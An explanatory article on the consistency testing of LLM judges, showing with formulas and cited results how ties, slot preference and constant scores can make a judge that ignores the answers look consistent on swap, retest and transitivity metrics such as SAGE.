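# Degenerate consistency in AI judges: ties, constant verdicts and hedged scores

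## AI judges and the three consistency tests

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that compares or scores the outputs of other models. The practice, often called LLM-as-a-judge, took its name and much of its method from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 and other models to grade chat assistants on open-ended questions. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), developers now use such judges to assess, compare and improve models. A judge can help improve a model by supplying the reward signal during training, picking the best of several candidate answers at run time, or filtering training examples. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) uses a panel of small judges to monitor whether a deployed system complies with regulations such as the EU AI Act.

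Users can check a judge against trusted labels, but many have none, because open-ended questions rarely come with a reference answer and human labelling is slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers and found that one comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of clearly different strength, and 10.4 minutes when a single model had written all of them. Human annotators also disagree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 66% on one well-known dataset and 63% on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues. (The better-known figure for MT-Bench, above 80%, leaves out ties.) So users often check the judge against itself instead.

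### What a judge returns

In the pairwise format with a tie option, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) permits three outputs: A, B, or C for a tie. Forced choice removes the tie option. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between two summaries of the same news article, first by forced choice and then with an "Equal" option.

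A judge can also score one answer at a time, commonly from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or mark it pass or fail. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer yes or no to each of ten checklist items for every short answer it marked.

Scores and pass marks can be turned into comparisons by letting the higher mark win and counting equal marks as ties. The number of ties depends heavily on the format. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran three judges over the same 15,406 answers. Two answers drawn at random received the same mark 50–58% of the time under accept-or-reject, 24–30% on a 1–5 scale, and 10–14% on a 0–100 scale. Across the formats they tried, the choice of format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability and the choice of judge for 0.4%. Some of this is arithmetic, since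 a judge with only two marks available has to give many answers the same one. A high tie rate (the share of pairwise verdicts that are ties) therefore can't be attributed to the judge without first accounting for the format.

### Slot verdicts and content verdicts

Suppose a pairwise judge compares two answers to the question "Why does ice float?" Answer P explains that water expands as it freezes, which leaves ice less dense than the liquid. Answer Q claims that cold things rise. The judge sees P in the first slot and Q in the second, and returns the slot verdict "first". The content verdict records the same decision by answer instead of position, so it is P.

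The two answers are then swapped so that Q comes first. If the judge returns "second", its slot verdict has changed but its content verdict is still P. If it returns "first" again, its slot verdict is unchanged but its content verdict has moved from P to Q. Only a tie is recorded the same way by slot and by content.

The difference between choosing the same answer twice and choosing the same slot twice is easy to miss in practice, because "first, first" looks like perfect agreement in a log of raw outputs. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) translate every label into the answer it refers to before they analyse order, and they count same-answer pairs separately from same-slot pairs. On 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist, Llama-3.1-8B named a winner on every call. It chose the same slot twice on 58 pairs and the same answer twice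 on 2.

### The swap test

A swap test presents each pair in both orders and checks that the content verdict stays the same. Write $c_i$ for the content verdict on pair $i$ in one order and $c'_i$ for the verdict in the other. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{swap consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c'_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ. For the ice question, with P first and then Q first:

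- "first", then "second": P both times, so the judge passes.
- "first", then "first": P, then Q, so it fails.
- "tie", then "tie": a tie both times, so it passes.

A judge can also fail by declaring a tie in one order and naming a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues sort all $N$ pairs into four groups. Let $C$ be the number of pairs with the same winner in both orders, $T$ the number with a tie in both, $B$ the number where the same slot wins both times, and $U$ the number with one tie and one winner. Consistency is $(C+T)/N$ and disagreement is $(B+U)/N$. Because a stable tie counts as much as a stable winner towards consistency, Zarei and colleagues also report the share of stable winners, $C/N$.

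Real judges often fail this test when the answers are close. Zarei and colleagues had judges choose between summaries of equal length and very similar content, with no ties allowed. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same slot both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### The retest

A retest repeats an identical request, order included, and checks that the verdict or score comes back the same. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) uses the smallest version, two requests per item. With more repeats one can compute a flip rate, which Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines as 1 minus the share of the most common outcome:

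$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_P,\, n_Q,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of repeats and each $n$ counts how often one outcome occurred. With 50 repeats:

- 43 verdicts for P, 5 for Q, 2 ties: the flip rate is 1 − 43/50 = 0.14.
- 25 for P, 25 for Q, no ties: 0.50.
- No verdict for either answer, 50 ties: 0.

The formula treats a tie as an outcome like any other, so fifty ties count as equally stable as fifty votes for P. This also explains how GPT-4.1-mini reached a flip rate of 56% on one question in Yagubyan's data, which Yagubyan describes as worse than a fair coin. With only two outcomes, the rate can't exceed 50%, so the judge must have returned ties on that question as well as votes for both answers. The average flip rate over 29 questions and two judges was 13.6%. This includes some order effects as well as retest inconsistency, because Yagubyan randomised the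 order of the answers from trial to trial.

A judge can give the same verdict whenever a pair is repeated in the same order, yet change it when the order is swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small judges on 100 pairs with deterministic decoding, meaning that the model always emits its most probable next token. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts for any judge, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

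### The transitivity test

A transitivity test collects verdicts on all pairs from a set of answers and checks that they fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The usual count goes by triples:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{triples whose verdicts fit no ranking}}{\binom{n}{3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and the denominator is the number of ways to choose three of them. Six answers give 15 pairs and 20 triples. Add a third answer, R, to the ice question:

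- P beats Q, Q beats R, P beats R: the ranking P, Q, R fits.
- P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P: a cycle, and no ranking fits.
- P ties with Q, Q ties with R, P beats R: again no ranking fits.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts only cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025) allows ties, so it also counts cases where P ties with Q and Q ties with R but P and R don't tie, and cases where P beats Q and Q beats R but P only ties with R. Feng and colleagues' SAGE suite counts how many verdicts would have to change for the verdicts to fit a ranking.

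Reported rates of intransitivity are mostly low. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It also points out that some triples cannot fail the test. If Q beats both P and R, the three verdicts form a consistent ranking whichever way the judge decides between P and R.

The choice of denominator can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of decided triples, but a triple counted as decided only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for each of its three pairs. In the worst settings, 117 to 161 of 800 triples met that condition, and order effects excluded the rest from the cycle count.

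### Three judges that do not read

All three tests compare a judge's verdicts with other verdicts by the same judge. They reorder the answers, resubmit them or link them in a chain of comparisons, but none of the formulas takes the answers' content into account. Zheng and colleagues partly recognized this problem in 2023. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under swapping from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they kept the plain prompt, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

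*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two probabilities. Invariance is the chance that a verdict stays the same under an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the chance that it changes under an edit that alters the correct verdict. A judge that always returns the same verdict, which the paper compares to a thermometer welded to one reading, has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Neither probability limits the other, so a judge's sensitivity can't be inferred from its invariance.

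A degenerate judge, in what follows, is one whose verdict does not depend on what the answers say. Three simple cases will recur: a judge that calls every pair a tie, a judge that always picks the first slot, and a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10. On the ice question they behave like this:

| Judge | P in the first slot | Q in the first slot | Flip rate on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tie | tie | tie | 0 |
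| Always first | P | Q | 0 |
| Always 7 | 7 and 7, so a tie | 7 and 7, so a tie | 0 |

All three judges score perfectly on the retest. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) notes the same of a judge that deterministically favours one position, and reports a partial case among real models: Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992, although its split between the two slots was 19 percentage points from even. The always-first judge fails the swap test on every pair if the evaluator records which answer won. The failure goes undetected if the evaluator records only slot labels, or follows the common rule of recording a tie whenever the two orders conflict.

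The swap test gives some evidence that a judge reads the answers. A judge that picks answer P in both orders has picked a different slot each time, so it either responded to something in the answers or picked P twice by chance. A judge that chooses slots by coin toss picks the same answer twice on half of all pairs. A tie in both orders is no evidence of reading, but the consistency score counts these ties together with repeated picks of the same answer.

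### Decisiveness, discrimination and wrong standards

Decisiveness and discrimination are different properties, so a judge that seldom ties is not necessarily a good one. Decisiveness is the share of pairwise verdicts that are not ties or, for scores, how far the scores separate the answers. Discrimination is the degree to which verdicts change with the content of the answers. The always-tie and always-7 judges have neither. The always-first judge is fully decisive because it picks a winner on every pair, but it has no discrimination. A judge that ties on most pairs and names a winner only when one answer is plainly better may discriminate rather well.

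A judge that discriminates between answers can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer passes all three tests, as long as no two answers are the same length. It picks the same winner in both orders, gives the same verdict when asked again, and produces verdicts that fit a ranking by length. It is not degenerate, because its verdicts depend on the answers, but it applies a wrong standard.

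Real judges favor longer text to differing degrees. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% when all summaries were held to a fixed length budget. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' summaries without a length budget. The preference for length probably depends as much on the material as on the judge.

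Several judges can also share a wrong standard that is hard to name. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, three AI judges ranked the three tested settings in the same order on every criterion, and the human annotators agreed with that order overall. On individual cases, though, the highest correlation between any judge and the human consensus was only 0.33.

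The two failures require different evidence. Showing that a standard is wrong requires knowing which answer is better, from labels or answers of known quality. Degeneracy is easier to detect, by editing the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. If three paragraphs are added to answer Q, the length judge will switch to it, but the judge that always ties will return a tie after any edit to either answer.

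## How ties satisfy swap and transitivity tests

A judge that calls every pair a tie would earn a perfect score on at least one published test suite, SAGE (Self-Assessing Gauge for Evaluators). Feng and colleagues released SAGE in December 2025 to grade judges without human labels.

SAGE contains 650 questions with six candidate answers each. The questions come from RewardBench2, a benchmark with labelled answers, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, so a full run takes 19,500 verdicts. The prompt allows ties. SAGE-Easy uses answers from six models of clearly different strength, and SAGE-Hard uses six answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash.

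### SAGE's two metrics

Write $y_{ij}$ for the verdict when answer $i$ is in the first slot and answer $j$ in the second. It is 1 if $i$ wins, −1 if $j$ wins and 0 for a tie. If the content verdict survives the swap, the sign flips, so $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs that break this rule:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}\neq -y_{ji}].$$

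This is simply 1 minus swap consistency.

Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before they all fit one ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\text{TOV} = \min_{O}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}\neq p_{ij}].$$

$O$ runs over all possible rankings, and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that $O$ implies. The sum covers both orders of each pair, so six answers contribute 30 verdicts. Feng and colleagues average both metrics over the questions, and lower values are better.

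The always-tie judge gives every $y_{ij}$ a value of 0. Since 0 = −0, no pair conflicts and IPI is 0. Ranking all six answers equal implies a tie on every pair, so no verdict has to change and TOV is also 0. The always-first judge gets an IPI of 1 and a TOV of 15.

### How little TOV adds to IPI

TOV looks like a separate test of transitivity, but most of it repeats IPI. Take a pair whose two orders conflict. Any ranking implies either opposite signs for the two orders or a tie in both, so it can match at most one of the two verdicts, and the other has to change. Each conflicting pair therefore adds at least 1 to TOV. With 15 pairs,

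$$\text{TOV} \geq 15 \times \text{IPI}.$$

The published results for SAGE-Hard sit close to this floor:

| Judge | IPI | 15 × IPI | TOV | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.250 | 3.750 | 4.079 | 0.329 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.331 | 4.965 | 5.183 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.436 | 6.540 | 6.700 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.460 | 6.900 | 7.756 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | 8.595 | 8.869 | 0.274 |
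| Human annotators | 0.332 | 4.980 | 6.523 | 1.543 |
| Always tie (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feng and colleagues tested thirteen general-purpose models. Across all of them, the floor accounts for 89–98% of TOV on SAGE-Hard and 94–99% on SAGE-Easy. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest scores on both versions, with an IPI of 0.072 and a TOV of 1.091 on SAGE-Easy. The highest IPI was 0.279 on SAGE-Easy, for Claude-3-Haiku, and 0.573 on SAGE-Hard, for Llama-3.1-8B. (The abstract puts both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 at nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat in the results is 0.436.)

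Transitivity affects the remainder. Overturning a stable pair, one on which the judge gave the same content verdict twice, requires changing both verdicts and so adds 2. Gemini-2.5-Pro's remainder of 0.329 therefore means that at most about one stable pair had to be overturned for every six questions. This doesn't prove that the judge is close to transitive, because a pair with conflicting verdicts adds 1 whichever verdict the ranking keeps. A judge with many such pairs is therefore easier to fit with a ranking.

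TOV can add more than this. The human annotators had almost the same IPI as Qwen3-235B, but their remainder was seven times as large. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human verdicts mix several people's standards. A single model that applies one standard, whether good or bad, avoids that source of contradiction.

### What the correlations with accuracy can establish

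Feng and colleagues argue, partly on mathematical grounds, that SAGE can stand in for a test of accuracy. The correct verdicts fit a ranking, so a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of changes needed to make its verdicts fit one. This makes TOV a valid lower bound on the number of errors. A high TOV therefore proves that a judge has made many mistakes, but a judge with a TOV of 0 could have made any number of them, even one on every pair.

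As empirical evidence, they also ranked the thirteen models by SAGE score and by error rate on labelled benchmarks, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where wrong answers are written to look attractive, the correlation was 0.802 for IPI and 0.791 for TOV. On 599 labelled questions from RewardBench2, it was 0.890 for IPI and 0.879 for TOV.

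These strong correlations are evidence that consistency is related to accuracy. Among ordinary language models, the more capable ones probably make fewer errors and are also affected less often by the order of the answers. But this pattern could appear even if none of the thirteen judges were degenerate, so it can't show how a degenerate judge would perform on SAGE.

If an always-tie judge joined the thirteen in the sample and had the lowest (best) IPI but the highest error rate, a user who picked the judge with the lowest IPI would pick the least accurate one. Provided no other ranks are tied, the correlation with RewardBench2 would fall from 0.89 to about 0.51, and the correlation with LLMBar from 0.80 to about 0.44.

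The labelled test on RewardBench2 also used a different format, in which the judge sees four answers and must choose one. A model that often ties in SAGE can't do so there, so a good result on RewardBench2 shows that the model can tell answers apart when it has to, but not how often it did so in SAGE, where it was free to tie.

Tie rates would show whether ties explain the judges' stability, but Feng and colleagues report none in the main text or appendices. Their comparison of formats provides weak evidence. They checked how often the answer with the higher separate score was also the one the judge preferred in a direct comparison. This happened on 32.5% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most stable judge on SAGE-Hard, and 40.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, the least stable. Read literally, the definition doesn't count a tie in either format as agreement, so frequent ties could explain Gemini-2.5-Pro's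 lower rate. Noisy scores could also explain it.

The missing tie rates also make it hard to interpret the improvements measured with SAGE. On SAGE-Hard, five of the six fine-tuned judges had an IPI 21–35% lower than their base models. The largest drop was from 0.815 to 0.528, for M-Prometheus-7B. The sixth judge, JudgeLRM-3B, had a higher IPI than its base model, 0.757 compared with 0.687. Having a model write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair cut IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair. They may well be right, but a rubric could also produce more stable ties, because a judge has no reason to choose between two answers that meet every item on it.

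### When ties lower swap consistency

It would be wrong to conclude that every extra tie makes a judge look more consistent. A few ties can make it look worse.

Suppose the judge ties on each call with probability $t$, independently of what it did in the other order. When both calls name a winner, they name the same answer with probability $c$. The judge passes the swap test if it ties twice or names the same winner twice, so

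$$\text{swap consistency} = t^2 + (1-t)^2c.$$

Now suppose instead that the pair determines whether the judge ties. On a share $t$ of pairs it ties in both orders, and on the rest it never ties. Then

$$\text{swap consistency} = t + (1-t)c.$$

With $c = 0.8$, the two assumptions give very different results:

| Tie rate $t$ | Ties independent on each call | Ties fixed by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
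| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If ties occur independently in the two orders, consistency first falls as the tie rate rises, because the judge often ties in one order and names a winner in the other. Consistency reaches its lowest point, 0.44, at a tie rate of 0.44, and returns to its starting value of 0.80 at a tie rate of about 0.89. If the pair being judged determines whether the judge ties, consistency rises with the tie rate over the whole range.

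Real judges presumably fall somewhere in between. Let each pair have its own tie probability, with mean $t$ and variance $v$ across pairs, and keep $c$ the same for all of them. Then

$$\text{swap consistency} = t^2 + (1-t)^2c + (1+c)v.$$

When $v = 0$, this reduces to the first formula. When $v$ takes its largest possible value, $t(1-t)$, every pair either always ties or never does, and this reduces to the second formula. For a judge with $c = 0.8$ and a tie rate of 0.3, ties raise consistency above 0.8 only once $v$ reaches 84% of its maximum, so ties have to be quite predictable from the pair.

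Some evidence suggests that ties are partly predictable. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages of known relevance to a search query. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45%, and they rose when the two passages were closer in relevance. When a model named a winner, it was right more than 85% of the time, and this held for every model. So these judges weren't degenerate, but they often declared a tie when one passage was better. If they also declare these ties after the passages are swapped, the ties will raise swap consistency even though they are wrong.

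However, whether a judge declares a tie depends on the judging format as well as the pair. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two formats on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately from 0 to 100, 66.5% of pairs received equal scores. The paper then examined 3,662 pairs with equal scores where a trusted reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 saw both answers together and was allowed to tie, it named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

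### Ties and rankings of three answers

Transitivity behaves in a similar way. Three answers make three pairs, and each pair has three possible verdicts, so there are 27 patterns. Thirteen of them fit a ranking:

| Ties among the three verdicts | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Among three items, exactly two ties always violate transitivity, because the third pair would have to tie as well. With exactly one tie, half the possible patterns violate it. For example, P ties with Q and Q beats R, but R beats P.

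Imagine a judge that ties on each pair with probability $t$ and otherwise picks a winner at random. The chance that its three verdicts fit a ranking is

$$t^3 + 1.5\,t(1-t)^2 + 0.75(1-t)^3.$$

The terms cover three ties, one tie and no ties. With no ties, the chance of satisfying transitivity is 0.75, since only the two cycles fail. At $t = 0.5$ it is about 0.41, close to its lowest value. It returns to 0.75 at a tie rate of about 0.90 and reaches 1 when the judge always ties. The judge ignores the answers throughout, yet its violation rate ranges from 0% to 60% depending on how often it ties.

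*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which ties caused 85–90% of transitivity violations. Of the 14 patterns that fail, 12 contain a tie, so a random judge that is equally likely to give each of the three verdicts would have ties in 86% of its violations. At a tie rate of 0.4, the figure would be 90%. Random verdicts with a moderate tie rate would produce the reported share, so it isn't evidence that judges handle ties worse than other verdicts.

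All this assumes that contradictions involving ties count as violations. If only cycles count, as in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, extra ties make violations less likely. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the count of cycles to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who introduced it as a test of human judges in paired-comparison experiments. For the random judge, the chance of a cycle among three answers is $0.25(1-t)^3$, which falls from 25% with no ties to 3% when half the verdicts are ties. At that tie rate, 59% of triples fail to fit a ranking if contradictions involving ties are also counted.

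### Why removing ties also reduces violations

*TrustJudge* finds that most of the violations it counts involve ties, and its remedy is to break the ties. A judge could also remove every violation by tying on every pair. In the random model, violations are most common when a judge ties on some pairs but not others, as real judges usually do, so moving the tie rate towards either 0 or 100% reduces them.

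The paper's metric, the non-transitivity ratio, takes every set of $k$ answers and counts the share that contain at least one contradiction:

$$\text{NTR}_k = \frac{V_k}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $V_k$ is the number of sets with a contradiction. A set of five answers contains ten triples, and a contradiction in any of them makes the set fail, so NTR₅ is higher than the rate for single triples. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the standard method gave an NTR₅ of 15.22% and an NTR₄ of 7.23%. If triples failed independently, both figures would imply that a little under 2% of triples fail.

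The standard method records a tie when the two orders conflict, so some of its ties come from order effects and not from the judge calling the answers equal. TrustJudge uses the probabilities behind the verdicts instead. For each pair it adds up, over the two orders, the probability that the judge gave to each answer and to a tie, and it picks the largest total. For example:

- In one order, the judge gives P 0.55, Q 0.35 and a tie 0.10.
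- In the other, it gives P 0.40, Q 0.45 and a tie 0.15.

The two orders have different winners, so the standard method records a tie. The totals are 0.95 for P, 0.80 for Q and 0.25 for a tie, so TrustJudge records P.

With this change, NTR₅ fell from 15.22% to 4.40% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 24.33% to 6.01% for GPT-4o, and from 54.69% to 17.76% for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest judge in the comparison. An alternative method, which chooses between the verdicts from the two orders according to which text is more predictable to the model, reduced Llama-3.1-70B's NTR₄ from 7.23% to 2.18%. The first method reduced it to 1.94%.

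A judge could achieve the same fall by breaking ties according to an irrelevant rule, such as length, so the accuracy figures matter. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with human-checked labels rose from 80.42% to 81.61%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 72.06% to 78.91%. These gains are better evidence than consistency alone, but they are weaker than they look because the accuracy measure counts a tie as wrong when the label names a winner. Breaking those ties at random would make about half of them correct, so TrustJudge would show some gain even if it did only that. Ruling this out would require its accuracy on the ties it broke. If that is well above 50%, the probabilities contained information that the standard method discarded.

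### A weak judge with few hard violations

GPT-3.5-Turbo's results as a judge show how much the treatment of near-ties matters. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared it with GPT-4-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for chat assistants. Neither judge had a tie option in the main experiment. For each pair of answers, they averaged the probability that the judge gave to each answer over both orders, with two calls per order. An average of 0.5 means no preference.

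They measured transitivity in two ways. A hard violation occurs when the winners on three pairs fit no ranking. A soft violation is a matter of degree, and depends on how far the probabilities depart from those that a consistent scale of quality would predict. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of winning add up along a chain:

$$\ln\frac{\phi_{AC}}{1-\phi_{AC}} = \ln\frac{\phi_{AB}}{1-\phi_{AB}} + \ln\frac{\phi_{BC}}{1-\phi_{BC}}.$$

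If A beats B with probability 0.75 and B beats C with probability 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or with probability 0.90. If a judge gives A only 0.60 against C, the violation is soft rather than hard, because A still wins. Xu and colleagues measure the gap for each pair with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, and average it over the three pairs.

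They tested four groups of three models, with different gaps in ability between them:

| Measure | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hard violations, any lead counts as a win | 0.25–2.86% | 0.25–1.99% |
| Hard violations, 0.475–0.525 counts as a tie | 3.98–8.45% | 20.87–22.86% |
| Soft violation score | 0.112–0.143 | 0.259–0.265 |

By the first measure, the weaker judge looks about as transitive as the stronger one. By the other two it is far worse.

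GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences depended mostly on the position of each answer. In a single order, they clustered near 0 and 1. Averaging over both orders cancelled them out and produced a sharp peak at 0.5. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of the three preferences switched sides when the answers were swapped. The winner of most pairs therefore depended on a tiny difference left after averaging.

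If those small differences were random, about 25% of triples would form cycles. The observed rate was below 2%, so something must have ordered the answers fairly consistently. Xu and colleagues suggest other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer text or for particular answer labels. A length bias would certainly produce few cycles. But they didn't test which bias was responsible, and a slight sensitivity to quality would also produce few cycles.

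When preferences between 0.475 and 0.525 count as ties, many of these tiny leads disappear while the larger ones remain. The judge's verdicts are then a mix of ties and wins, and hard violations rise above 20%. A band wide enough to turn every verdict into a tie would bring the rate back to zero.

The soft score stays high for a different reason, probably the order of the calculation. For hard violations, Xu and colleagues average the two orders first and then look for a contradiction. For the soft score, they measure the departure from Bradley–Terry first and average afterwards, so slot preferences don't cancel. Suppose a judge gives whichever answer comes first a probability of 0.95. With A shown before B and C, and B shown before C, it gives A 0.95 against C and B 0.95 against C. That implies that A and B are equally good, so A should get 0.50 against B. The judge gives it 0.95, which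 is a large soft violation. If the orders were averaged first, all three preferences would be 0.50 and there would be no violation.

With the tie band in place, averaging preferences over both answer orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's hard violations by 17–44% compared with assigning the order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences still clearly favoured one answer, whereas averaging mainly created ties for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

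Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo an explicit tie option, in a test on three models of similar ability with a prompt that asked it to reason before answering. When any lead counted as a win, hard violations rose from 47 to 92 of the 805 instructions. With the tie band, they fell slightly, from 153 to 144, probably because the band had already turned the closest preferences into ties and the new option changed less. With a checklist added to the prompt, the tie option increased violations under both rules, from 52 to 139 without the band and from 177 to 193 with it.

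## Judges that always favour one slot or one label

A common way of processing verdicts makes the always-first judge look identical to a judge that always declares a tie, even though it never declares one. Its results depend heavily on how the evaluator orders the answers and records the verdicts.

### The retest and the raw swap test

As the ice question showed, the always-first judge passes every retest and fails the raw swap test on every pair.

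With SAGE's six answers, the judge's two verdicts conflict on all 15 pairs, so IPI is 1 and TOV is at least 15. Any strict ranking of the answers contradicts exactly one of the two verdicts on each pair, so TOV equals this minimum of 15. The part of TOV above the minimum, which could reflect intransitivity, is therefore 0.

A high failure rate on the swap test can also rule out noise as the only cause. Suppose a judge chooses P, Q or a tie with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $t$, whatever the order. Two independent calls agree with probability $p^2+q^2+t^2$, which is never below 1/3, so on average at most two-thirds of pairs can conflict. Without ties, the limit is one-half. Feng and colleagues checked 1,120 pairs while designing SAGE and found conflicts on 76.2% of them for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Noise alone can't explain Llama's figure, so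 the order of the answers must have influenced it. The other two figures could come from noise, a slot preference or both.

### One judge, three transitivity results

If the evaluator always shows the answers in the order of a list, the always-first judge prefers the earlier answer in every pair. Its verdicts fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is just the order of the list.

Verdicts from a single order can't reveal where such a ranking came from. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical model of human and AI verdicts, writes the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer as

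$$\ell_{AB} = 2(\theta + \beta),$$

where $\theta$ is the preference for that answer and $\beta$ is the pull of its slot. One order reveals only the sum. Moving the answer to the other slot reverses the sign of $\beta$, so two orders are enough to separate the terms.

A judge that always picks the first answer can get perfect accuracy when the order is fixed. According to Norman and colleagues, the standard loader for RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, always puts the answer that humans chose first, so this judge would be right on all 2,981 pairs. Norman and colleagues instead randomised the order of each pair, which would reduce the judge's accuracy to about 50%.

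Random slots have a similar effect on transitivity. If a coin toss decides which answer comes first and the evaluator asks about each pair once, a judge that always picks the first answer is in effect picking winners at random. A quarter of triples are then cyclic on average. With six answers, that is an average of 5 of the 20 triples, and all 15 verdicts fit one ranking only about 2% of the time.

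In the third protocol, the evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and records a tie whenever the winners differ. A judge that always picks the first answer chooses a different winner in each order, so every pair is recorded as a tie, and a ranking with all answers equal fits these results perfectly.

Real judges usually favour a slot on only some pairs. Suppose a judge picks the same slot in both orders on a random share $s$ of pairs and follows one correct ranking on the rest. If it sees each pair once, in random order, each verdict is wrong with probability $e = s/2$, and a triple is cyclic with probability $e(1-e)$. If it sees each pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts count as ties, a triple fits no ranking, even one that allows ties, with probability $s(1-s)(1+2s)$.

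| Share of pairs decided by slot | Raw swap consistency | Cyclic triples, random slots | Failing triples, conflicts recorded as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 11% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 23% | 47% |
| 90% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

By the last column, a judge that ignores the answers entirely is better than one that ignores them on a quarter of pairs.

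Leaving out conflicting pairs can make a judge with a strong slot preference look more consistent than one with a weaker preference. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles only in decided triples, those with a stable winner on all three pairs. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot both times on 52% of pairs. Only 117 of its 800 triples were decided, and none contained a cycle. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot both times on 25% of pairs and had six cycles among its 352 decided triples.

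Zarei and colleagues also divide the number of cycles by all 800 triples, so as not to reward a judge for being "too biased to rank anything". But an always-first judge still scores 0%, because it has no decided triples and therefore no cycles to count. Its bias is visible in the number of decided triples.

### The conflict-as-tie rule

The rule that an answer must win in both orders goes back to MT-Bench. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suggested two ways to deal with order effects. An evaluator could assign slots at random and rely on a large sample to even out the effects, or ask in both orders and declare a tie unless the same answer won twice. They considered the second more conservative and used it in their experiments.

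Evaluators still use this rule, and it is part of the standard method that *TrustJudge* tries to improve on. It is a reasonable way to choose a winner because it stops an answer from winning on its slot alone. But it is a mistake to read the recorded ties as the judge's opinion.

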